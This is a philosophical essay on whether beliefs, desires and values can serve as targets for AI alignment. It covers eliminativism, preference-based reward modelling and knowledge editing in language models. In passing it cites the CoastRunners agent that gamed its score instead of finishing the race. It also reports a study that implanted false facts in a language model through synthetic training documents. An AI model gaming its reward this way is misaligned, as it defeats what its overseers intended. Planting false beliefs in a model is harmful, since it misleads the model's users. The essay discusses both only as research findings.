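# If Folk Psychology Is a Flawed Theory: What Becomes of Human Values as a Target for AI Alignment

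## Folk psychology and what value alignment takes from it

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and intentions. We might say that Anna takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition. Anna might believe, hope or fear that it will rain. Children learn to talk this way without lessons, and adults rarely notice they are doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* notes that philosophers think the practice underlies moral, legal, educational and clinical work. In law, for example, the difference between murder and an accident is largely one of intent.

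Value alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. People who work on it also speak of preferences and intentions, and all of these words come from folk psychology. Some philosophers hold that folk psychology is a false theory and that its beliefs and desires do not exist. Others keep beliefs and desires only as a way of predicting behaviour. If either group is right, it is unclear whether "human values" refers to anything engineers could align a system to, or what they should use instead.

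### A theory that could be false

The central generalisation of folk psychology is roughly that if someone wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it, they will tend to do Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* adds "barring certain conditions". This qualification is important because someone who wants to stay dry may still forget their umbrella, or want even more to keep their hands free.

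In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people inherit their picture of the mind from their culture, as a primitive theory, rather than getting it by looking inward. On this account beliefs and desires are like electrons, which nobody observes directly but people posit to explain what they do observe. In the common-sense theory, a belief has causes and effects. Seeing dark clouds causes the belief that it will rain, which helps cause someone to reach for an umbrella. A belief also has content, meaning that it is about something, in this case rain. Sellars thought the inherited theory was correct, but a theory can be wrong, and Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that this one is.

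Beliefs and desires might not exist even if folk psychology is not a theory. Simulation theorists deny that it is one, and hold that people predict one another by running their own decision-making offline: Anna's neighbour imagines wanting to stay dry, takes the forecast into account, and sees what he would do. If that is all he does, he seems to have no theory that could turn out false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who denies the existence of beliefs needs only two claims: that people have a concept of belief which sets some requirements, and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, belong to no scientific theory, and that doesn't make them more likely to exist. The neighbour's simulation might even run on inner states of a quite different kind, which he misdescribes as beliefs and desires.

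### Four views of beliefs and desires

How much of a theory's vocabulary remains usable depends on how the theory fails. There are four views of beliefs and desires, each with an everyday comparison.

**Realism** holds that beliefs and desires are real inner states with roughly the causes, effects and contents that folk psychology gives them. Realists expect researchers to correct the details, perhaps many of them, without finding that these states don't exist. They compare this to the history of light. People once had badly mistaken ideas about it, and physicists eventually identified it with electromagnetic radiation rather than concluding that there was no such thing.

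**Fragmentation** is the view that a folk term such as "desire" covers several different real states that science should name separately. The term is like "weed", which botanists don't use as a category because it groups unrelated plants that gardeners dislike. The philosopher Paul Griffiths made the best-known argument of this kind about emotion. Fear and anger can be fast, automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, jealousy and shame depend much more on thought, and other emotions are largely social constructions. Griffiths concluded that different mechanisms almost certainly produce them and that scientific psychology should drop the general category of emotion, which doesn't mean denying that people feel fear.

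The **stance view**, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that attributing them predicts its behaviour well. On this view, beliefs and desires are like a lorry's centre of gravity. A driver who knows where it is can predict when the lorry will tip over, and nobody objects that it isn't one of the lorry's parts. A related but more radical view, mental fictionalism, treats talk of beliefs as a kind of make-believe, like saying that a jilted man has a broken heart. That seems to misdescribe ordinary speakers, who would find it absurd if a defence lawyer argued that her client could not have acted on a desire because desires are fictions.

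**Elimination** is the view that belief and desire will turn out not to exist, just as demons did. People once explained bizarre behaviour by demonic possession. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing we could sensibly identify as a malevolent spirit, so people concluded that demons don't exist.

Breaking up a category, such as weeds, is easy to confuse with denying that its members exist, as with demons, because scientists stop using the word in both cases. Ramsey argues in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* that Griffiths and others like him are not eliminativists, because they break up a category without denying that its members exist. Tümkaya (2026) disagrees in *Method Before Ontology*. He reads the founders of eliminativism as offering a method for revising, replacing or retiring psychological terms under scientific pressure, with conclusions about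 what exists coming only afterwards. On that reading, breaking up a category is a valid use of the method. Tümkaya may well be right about the history, but Ramsey's distinction is more useful for alignment, because an engineer who learns that her target is really three things can choose among them or try to serve all three, which she can't do if the target doesn't exist.

The line between terms we keep when a theory proves wrong, like "light", and terms we drop, like "demon", is also less sharp than the examples suggest. Stephen Stich, who once supported eliminativism, later pointed out that philosophers have no agreed rule for how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that nobody needs such a rule to see that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. That is true, but "desire" is a less clear case. A realist and an eliminativist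 could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether to keep the word.

### What the system is supposed to match

An alignment target is whatever an AI system is meant to conform to, and well-known statements of the aim name different targets. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "which we really desire". The more recent Asilomar AI Principles refer to human values, and the machine learning researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues wrote in 2018 of the user's intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares these formulations and argues that they are not equivalent. He distinguishes six possible targets: instructions, intentions, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if better informed, interests and values.

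Gabriel does not sort the targets by how much they owe to folk psychology, but the sorting is not hard to do.

| Alignment target | What the system does | Debt to folk psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Small, so long as it takes the words literally |
| Intentions | What the person means it to do | Complete |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows that they prefer | Depends on whether a preference is an inner state or a summary of choices |
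| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Complete, since it involves both wanting and believing |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Small on most accounts of well-being |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Depends on what "values" means |

Instructions seem a safe target for anyone who doubts folk psychology, because a sentence is public and exists whether or not desires do. But following an instruction literally can produce a result nobody wanted, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The natural remedy is to have the system work out what the person meant, which is a question about intentions. Companies that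 favour instructions have the same problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the company's October 2026 revision of its rules for model behaviour, says models should follow a chain of command rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own, but a model still has to interpret the commands.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which an observer attributes to a person from choices or statements. An economist can treat revealed preferences as just a compact record of choices, which requires no inner state. But Gabriel's reasons for distrusting revealed preferences as an alignment target rely on inner states. People choose things that harm them, out of addiction or ignorance. Some want to see others fail. People who have lived with deprivation come to ask for little, and Gabriel concludes that preferences are a poor guide to what people really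 want or deserve. Comparing what people chose with what they really wanted requires more than a record of their choices.

Interests depend least on folk psychology. Gabriel's examples include physical health, nutrition, shelter and education, and a broken leg is bad for the person who has it under any theory of the mind. But some philosophers think well-being consists in getting what one desires, and on their account a theory that discredits desires also discredits interests. Gabriel's list also includes a sense of self-worth, which is hard to describe without mentioning what a person believes about herself.

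### Two meanings of "values"

"Values" can mean a person's attitudes, as in "Maria values honesty", or what is good, as in "Honesty is good", which could be true even if nobody had ever thought about it. Eliminating folk psychology eliminates only values in the first sense. If eliminativism is correct, Maria does not value honesty, at least not in the sense her friends mean, but honesty could still be good.

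Gabriel defines values in the second sense, as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. Philosophers dispute whether there are any such facts. He thinks the dispute matters less than one might expect, because in practice developers would have to align AI with some set of beliefs about value and not with value itself. He is surely right about what developers can do, but a belief about value is a propositional attitude, so this target still depends on folk psychology. His own proposal depends on it too, because he wants fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and endorsing a principle is a mental act.

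So moral truth offers the eliminativist a way out only in principle. The eliminativist still has to explain how a system could learn what is good without consulting what people believe or want. Truths about value may also depend on psychology. If an outcome is good because it satisfies somebody's desires, a world without desires contains no goods of that kind.

### How ratings become a reward function

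Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method for aligning language models, avoids these questions. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, but a likely continuation may not be helpful or safe. The method corrects for this by having people compare responses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which researchers give a model a prompt, collect two responses, and have a rater pick the one that better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness. They repeat this many times to produce a long list of preferred and rejected responses.

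The researchers then train a second model to score any response. This model serves as the reward function, which in machine learning represents an agent's goal by assigning a number to each outcome or action. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater picks one over the other. If response A scores *a* and response B scores *b*, the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Finally, the researchers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation,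 skips the separate scoring model but learns from the same kind of comparisons.

This arithmetic requires only picks, whether or not the rater has desires. A bored rater who always clicked on the longer answer would supply data of the right form, and so would another language model, which researchers now often use in place of people. Folk psychology enters when someone interprets the pick as showing what the rater prefers, and her preferences as showing what she values. Some researchers have been careful about this. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and others at OpenAI, who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

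### What 94 alignment papers mean by "values"

That sort of care seems rare. For a review from August 2026, Smart and colleagues took four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback and searched Semantic Scholar for papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They found 576 papers, ranked them by citations, discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94. Five of them read the papers, with two readers for each, and filled in a form of 13 questions, such as whether the paper defines value and whether it treats values as fixed or changing.

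They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. About 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 91% do not specify which group's values they mean.

Utility maximisation is the idea that an agent picks the option with the highest expected payoff, where each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. This closely resembles the central generalisation of folk psychology, with utilities in place of desires, probabilities in place of beliefs, and "does whatever scores highest" in place of "tends to do Y". Researchers who replace "values" with "preferences" because it sounds more scientific are therefore still using folk psychology, in a stricter version that can be false in more ways.

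However, the figures for preferences and utility should be discounted somewhat. The four starting papers all work with human preference data, so papers that cite them were likely to do the same. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, since maximising a reward is part of the standard method. A researcher can maximise a reward during training without believing that people maximise anything, so the 87% is good evidence about the techniques in use but weaker evidence about researchers' theories of people.

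The coding is also less reliable than the summary suggests. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between coders of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. The coders agreed 86% of the time on preferences versus principles and 84% on utility maximisation. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but two coders who each answered "no" at random to 79% of the papers would agree on about two thirds of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.22 for that question. Raw agreement on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic was 51%, so the finding that 53% of papers treat them as static is very weak evidence. Smart and colleagues do say that they don't claim to have built an objective survey, and that such questions are hard to reduce to two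 or three possible answers.

It seems safest to read "79%" as "most". Even that matters, because an undefined term keeps its everyday meaning, and the everyday meaning of "human values" comes from folk psychology. Leaving a term undefined isn't a fault in itself, and many good papers on diet never define hunger.

### Conflict and change are separate problems

Critics of alignment more often complain that human values conflict and that they change. Großmann (2026) makes both complaints in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that human values do not provide a single, unchanging target. Values differ between people and between groups, and even a single decision may have no outcome that everyone wants. Values are also hard to infer, since behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of them. They change over time too, and many people have abandoned views on gender, sexuality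 and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago. AI systems may cause some of this change. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where a system influences the preferences by which people will later judge it. For instance, widespread contact with AI agents might make people more willing to let such agents act on their own.

All of this could be true even if folk psychology were flawless. Two people's values can conflict only if both people have values, and Maria's values can change only if she already had some. Elimination would create a problem even for one person at a single time, without any disagreement or change of mind.

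The remedies differ too. To address the problem of conflict, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose using a fair process to choose the principles for AI. Großmann replies that this moves the difficulty from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Whoever is right, a fair process needs input from its participants, and it is hard to say what they would contribute if none of them believes or wants anything.

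Großmann's point about inference bears more directly on folk psychology. When researchers fail to recover a value from someone's behaviour, they can't tell from the failure whether the value is well hidden or absent. He finds a similar ambiguity in "intention", which can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody settles the meaning in advance, almost any harmful result can count as unintended afterwards. A realist will take this as a reason to measure intentions more carefully, while someone who holds the fragmentation view will suspect that there was never a single thing to measure.

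## Churchland's case for eliminating beliefs and desires

An eliminativist suspects that there were never any beliefs or desires to measure. The best-known argument for this view is still in Churchland's 1981 paper, which compares the laws of folk psychology with the laws of physics. Saying that a stone has a mass of five kilograms relates the stone to a number, and physical laws rely on arithmetical relations between such numbers. Saying that Tom fears that it will rain relates Tom to a proposition, and the laws of folk psychology rely on logical relations between propositions. For example, anyone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case. Churchland then evaluates folk psychology as he would any theory, by how much it explains, whether it has improved, and how well it fits with neighboring sciences.

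### The record of folk psychology

Folk psychology explains why Anna took her umbrella but not why she sleeps for a third of her life. Churchland's list of unexplained phenomena also includes mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, perceptual illusions, and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. He puts the most emphasis on learning, which folk psychology treats as acquiring and rearranging beliefs. But a child must first learn how to form and handle beliefs, and that earlier learning can't itself consist of handling beliefs.

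The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Terence Horgan and James Woodward with the obvious reply that an incomplete theory need not be false. A theory of the tides, for example, can be true even though it doesn't explain earthquakes. Churchland partly accepts this, writing that these failures show only that folk psychology is superficial and might well be false. The learning example is stronger than the others because folk psychology does offer an account of learning, and that account can't be the whole truth. Still, a realist can grant that babies learn by some other process and that beliefs come later.

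Churchland also argues that folk psychology has stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and over two or three thousand years they have retreated to explaining only humans and the higher animals this way. Even there, he thinks, we do hardly any better than Sophocles did. Defenders answer that folk psychology has inspired much fruitful research in scientific psychology. For instance, the neuroscientists who separated wanting a thing from liking it started from two everyday words. If we credit every improvement on an everyday concept to science, folk psychology will look stagnant however much psychologists build on it.

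Churchland thinks folk psychology's greatest weakness is its poor fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together give a connected account of human beings, and he sees no prospect of fitting beliefs into it. He compares folk psychology to alchemy on the eve of modern chemistry. The usual reply is functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, looking for beliefs in the brain's wiring is like looking for a program's symbols in a computer's circuits.

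Churchland replies that an alchemist could have said the same. Alchemists held that metals shine and melt because the spirit of mercury is in them. Faced with chemistry, an alchemist might have redefined "having the spirit of mercury" as a functional state, the state of anything that shines, melts when heated and so on, whatever its atoms. Alchemy would then have escaped refutation while remaining a terrible theory. Churchland seems right that functionalism can't vindicate beliefs by itself, but the parallel is weaker than he suggests. By his own account, alchemists owed their successes mostly to craft knowledge handed down from master to apprentice, rather than to their theory. Anna's neighbour, by contrast, predicts that she will take an umbrella by attributing a belief and a desire to her. Eliminativists respond that false theories often look successful until a better one comes along.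 That is true, but nobody yet has a better way of making this prediction about Anna.

People also object that they can notice their own beliefs and desires. Churchland answers that introspection is a habit of applying concepts to oneself, and that it is no more reliable than those concepts. People in antiquity thought they could see the heavens turning, when in fact the Earth was turning. If he is right, a rater who says which response she prefers is applying a theory to herself rather than reporting an inner fact, and that theory may be wrong.

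Finally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an induction from other common-sense theories. Folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all turned out to be badly wrong, and the mind is a harder subject than any of them, so it would be surprising if people had got it right at the first attempt. In the 1981 paper, though, Churchland lists old errors mainly to show that common sense contains theories at all. His examples include the beliefs that weight is an intrinsic feature of a body and that the sphere of the heavens turns daily. But things still have weight and there are still stars, even though people were wrong about both. The induction is a good reason to expect serious mistakes in folk psychology, but a much weaker reason to expect that beliefs and desires don't exist.

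Churchland claimed only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, a more modest conclusion than his reputation suggests. He also sketched a possible replacement, in which neuroscientists describe the state of a brain as a solid shape in four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone confidently accepts would then be a one-dimensional projection of that shape, like a shadow. It would carry information about the speaker without describing her accurately. The same would presumably be true of a stated preference, so researchers could still learn from it, but they would be wrong to treat it as a report of what she wants.

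### A network with no separate beliefs

To eliminate beliefs, someone would have to show that nothing in the head has the features a belief must have. General complaints about folk psychology don't show this. In 1983 Stephen Stich argued that a scientific psychology should not classify mental states by what they are about, because such classifications are vague and break down for very young children and people with mental illness. Stich saw that this isn't enough to eliminate beliefs. Chairs exist even though they aren't a useful scientific category, and Frances Egan makes a similar comparison in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*.

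Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, set out to do this, on one condition. They say that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", which means that beliefs are separate states, each with a content, and each able to cause something on one occasion and have no effect on another. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. When she goes there, we assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go.

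They then trained a small neural network, Network A, that stored information without seeming to meet these requirements. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its task was to sort 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", into true and false. The input for each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a connection weight, sums the results, adds a number called its bias, and uses the total to compute a value that it sends to the output unit. Training adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for the six false ones. The network also correctly classified two new propositions, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

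If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has only 73 adjustable numbers, so the 16 answers have to share them. No group of weights holds "Dogs have fur" and nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in some particular answer. To bring this out they trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a card index this would mean one more card. Network B instead differed from Network A in many places, and no part of it corresponded to the extra fact. (This comparison is less telling than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up different throughout even when they learn exactly the same things.)

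If human memory works like Network A, then nothing in Alice's head can be the desire that caused her to go to the office while another desire played no part. The argument concerns beliefs, but Ramsey and colleagues say it extends to desires and the other propositional attitudes.

Some critics objected that the networks were toy models that would never scale up to thousands of propositions and could not learn an individual fact in one step, as Henry can. Ramsey and colleagues left this open, since they claimed only that *if* networks of this kind are the right model of human memory, there are no beliefs. That makes the claim easy to defend, but finding out whether people have beliefs still requires evidence about people.

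Other critics looked for the beliefs elsewhere in the network. The belief that dogs have fur might be the distinct pattern of activity that "Dogs have fur" produces in the four hidden units (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that this pattern disappears as soon as the input changes, whereas most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

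Daniel Dennett and John Heil replied that folk psychology never required separate parts. On their reading, saying that Alice went to see her assistant may only mean that she would have stayed at home if he had been away. That could be true whatever her neurons look like. I suspect many ordinary speakers would accept this, although they also say things like "it suddenly came back to me where the keys were", which sounds more like retrieving a particular item.

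Ramsey and colleagues could not dismiss one reply, that a network might store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed. A computer can scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory and still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a storage method in networks would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to their critics to find one.

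### Looking for single facts inside language models

Researchers can now look for such hidden storage in networks with billions of weights. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers aims to explain AI systems' mechanisms in terms of propositional attitudes. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of a system's most relevant beliefs and desires, and he thinks AI safety depends on knowing a system's goals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines the separate question of whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its choices.

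Some of the best evidence that language models store facts separately comes from editing those facts. On one influential view, certain layers of a model work like a lookup table. The words "Marie Curie" produce a key, which retrieves a value containing what the model has stored about her. The ROME method, from 2022, finds the layer that matters for a given fact and changes its weights so that the same key retrieves something else. A later method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts in a single pass. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts in these models as "distributed but partially localizable", which is more localization than one would expect from Network A.

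But the edits are less precise than this suggests. According to *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, current methods disturb other facts about the same subject and fail to change facts that follow from the edited one. For example, editing a person's birthplace in the model may also change its answer about that person's employer.

Editing a fact may not even remove the old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited three models so that they would answer, for example, that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. For each model and editing method, they then trained a single "mask", which selects weights to delete from the edited layer, to undo many edits at once. Deleting between 4.5% and 15.3% of that layer's weights made the model favour the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used to train the mask. When they applied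 the mask before editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit produces an exaggerated signal that drowns out the old fact without erasing it. If so, a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far an implanted fact spreads. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and then set it tasks like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Surgical editing did badly, often changing one consequence of the fact but not others, though it was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to split a detailed story into single-sentence edits. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the false fact worked much better. The model then used the fact in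 related tasks and mostly kept to it when challenged, except when the fact was wildly implausible. One model with an implanted inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

This result poses a difficulty for the view that beliefs are separate parts, because the method that produced the most belief-like behaviour did not try to locate where a belief is stored. The method also needed 40,000 documents, whereas Henry needs to be told something only once.

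Other researchers look for a general mark of truth by recording a model's internal activity as it processes true and false statements, then searching for a direction that separates the two. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this works well for simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France". But the direction changes from layer to layer. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a direction learned from plain statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards, so it classed "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The directions also became less reliable when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. So there doesn't seem to be a single internal marker of truth. Such a direction also describes passing activity, which Ramsey and colleagues had already refused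 to count as belief.

The work that bears most directly on their argument is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple parts that add up to the original. They optimised the split so that only a small fraction of the parts matters for any input, and so that the model still works when an adversary chooses which of the other parts to remove. They could then edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. For this network, at least, it does make sense to ask which parts were at work on a given occasion. However, the behaviours they trace in detail, closing brackets and choosing a gendered pronoun, look more like skills than like the belief that dogs have fur.

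None of this settles how human brains store beliefs. Language models learn from text, by a procedure that brains probably don't use, so a fact with a rough location in Llama may have none in a person, or the reverse. But the newer work undermines any quick inference from "the brain is a network" to "the brain has no separate beliefs", because not every trained network is as tangled as Network A. There is even less evidence about desires. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns facts that link a subject to an object, such as a person to a birthplace, because these are the easiest to edit and to score. Wanting to stay dry and valuing honesty don't have that form.

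### Can an eliminativist recommend anything?

Many people's first objection to eliminativism is that nobody could sincerely assert it. Asserting something requires believing it, they say, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Churchland answers with an analogy he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people held that living things are alive because they contain vital spirit. Suppose someone denies this, and a vitalist replies that without vital spirit the speaker would be dead and his words meaningless noise. The vitalist has assumed the theory in dispute, as has a critic who assumes that asserting requires believing.

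In alignment, the objection takes a practical form. Suppose an engineer proposes a value-eliminativist programme, an approach to alignment whose target doesn't assume that people have values, desires or preferences. Presumably she recommends it because she wants AI to be safe and believes her proposal would help. But if nobody wants anything, it is hard to see why anyone should adopt her target over another, or bother with alignment at all.

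The vitalism reply partly works here too. The engineer can say that something goes on in her when she recommends a target, and that a future science will describe it without mentioning desires. But biologists were justified in dropping vital spirit because they could explain how organisms feed, grow and reproduce without it. Eliminativists have no comparable account of what separates recommending a target from just saying the words, or a good recommendation from a bad one. Churchland says that our normative concerns would not end, and that a mature neuroscience would let us reconstitute them at a more revealing level, but neuroscience has not yet done so.

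Another, simpler answer is that the engineer doesn't have to be an eliminativist. Without contradicting herself, she can think it quite likely that people have desires and still prefer, as a precaution, a target that would make sense if they didn't.

Paul Boghossian offers a version of the objection that is harder to answer, arguing that the case against the content of beliefs works equally well against the meaning of sentences. If nothing in anyone's head is about rain, there seems to be no reason the word "rain" should be about it. And if sentences have no truth conditions, the eliminativist can't say that "People have beliefs" is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that Boghossian assumes a theory of meaning that many eliminativists reject. They admit that eliminativists would need a different theory, and that developing one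 is a large enough task to make eliminativism implausible, though not incoherent.

### From a false theory to no desires

Even if Churchland is right that folk psychology is radically false, it doesn't follow that there are no desires. Stich came to accept this, and in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he argued that a false theory of desire shows that there are no desires only if we add a particular theory of how words refer. In a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, he gave most of his space to this bigger issue and called their disagreement over networks "relatively fussy and technical".

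On one such theory, a word like "desire" refers to whatever fits most of what people say about desires. If nothing fits, the word refers to nothing, and the eliminativist is right. On a rival theory, a word refers to whatever first prompted its use, so "Aristotle" would still name the same man even if most of our stories about him were false. People could likewise be wrong about nearly everything to do with desires and still have them.

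Each theory gives odd results in some cases. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about so much that a strict version of the first theory would imply that their planets didn't exist. The philosopher William Lycan leans the other way, and would give up large parts of the common-sense account of belief but still say that beliefs exist. Ramsey and colleagues object that on so liberal a view, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things release, exists too. We would have to say that it is oxygen and that early chemists were very wrong about it. Ramsey and colleagues had already conceded that telling the two kinds of case apart is a judgment call. Stich had pointed out that there is no agreed rule for doing so, which is as much a problem for realists as for eliminativists.

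The same goes for "value", in the sense in which Maria values honesty. According to common sense, her values are fairly stable, guide her in many different situations, and are things she would stand by on reflection. Suppose psychologists find nothing in her with these features, only a mixture of habits, flashes of approval and well-rehearsed phrases, and this mixture is what has led her friends to talk about her values all along. The first theory of reference implies that Maria has no values, while the second implies that her values are this mixture.

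For the engineer, this is mostly a disagreement about a word. She was looking for something stable enough to learn from data and authoritative enough to be worth obeying, and she hasn't found it under either theory. So Stich's argument may defend the existence of values without showing that they can serve as an alignment target. It would be better to ask which features of values a given alignment method relies on, and whether anything in people has those features.

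### What elimination would take from alignment

If there are no beliefs or desires, AI can't be aligned with intentions, informed preferences, or values understood as attitudes. Some safety goals that aren't stated in terms of values would be lost too. For example, deceiving someone roughly means giving them a false belief on purpose, so developers would have to rewrite a rule against deceiving users, perhaps as a rule against producing false statements.

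Revealed preferences would remain as a record of clicks, but researchers would lose their usual reason for calling some clicks mistakes. When a tired rater picks the worse of two responses, researchers say that her choice didn't reflect her preference. An eliminativist could instead call a click a mistake if the rater would reverse it on seeing the same pair again, or if most other raters would choose differently. Both are measurable, but a rater can make the same mistake twice, and one who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily mistaken.

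Even if beliefs and desires don't exist, people still have interests such as physical health, and a locked door still limits where they can go. Social norms also remain, provided that researchers can identify approval and disapproval from what people do. Literal instructions and written rules are less secure, because they are useful only if sentences have meanings. If Boghossian is right that arguments against beliefs also count against meanings, an eliminativist who proposes a written rule as the target will first need a new account of what it is for a system to follow a rule.

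## Experiments that separate wanting from liking

The neuroscience of reward is a good test of fragmentation because it seems to split desire into several real states. People ordinarily assume that we want what we enjoy and that our choices show it. Since around 1990 the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems. They use "liking" for the pleasure of having something and "wanting" for the pull towards it, which a cue such as the smell of coffee can set off. They separate both from reward learning, by which an animal finds out which cues predict which rewards.

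"Wanting" is in quotation marks because it is more primitive than ordinary wanting. Someone who wants to be home by six has a goal she could state. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes ordinary wanting in this way, as a desire *that* something be so, which makes it a propositional attitude. "Wanting", in contrast, attaches to cues and may involve no thought about the outcome.

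### Rats that enjoyed sugar but would not seek it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. If so, an animal without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar. Berridge and Robinson tested this by giving 28 rats a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons (*What is the role of dopamine in reward?*, 1998). Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them. Berridge and Robinson fed theirs by stomach tube and analysed the 12 that never began to eat on their own. On average, these rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two key brain regions. Three had lost more than 99% in both.

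Rats that won't eat can't show that they like sugar by choosing it, so the researchers watched their faces. Rats lick at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When the researchers ran sugar water into the rats' mouths and counted these reactions in slow-motion video, the depleted rats licked as much as the ten controls. They also licked more when the sugar was stronger, and gaped at bitter quinine.

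Rats still make these faces after surgeons disconnect the forebrain, so the faces could have been mere reflexes. To test this, the researchers gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. The depleted rats came to gape at the drink as the controls did, which rats with a disconnected forebrain can't learn to do. This suggests that the faces reflected a real evaluation and that the rats could still learn about rewards without dopamine. Berridge and Robinson left open whether the rats could also have learned a new liking.

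Three fully depleted rats are a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews work on mice that are genetically unable to make dopamine. These mice climb their cage walls without difficulty but would starve surrounded by food, and when helped to eat, they still prefer sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting one.

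### A cue that became attractive overnight

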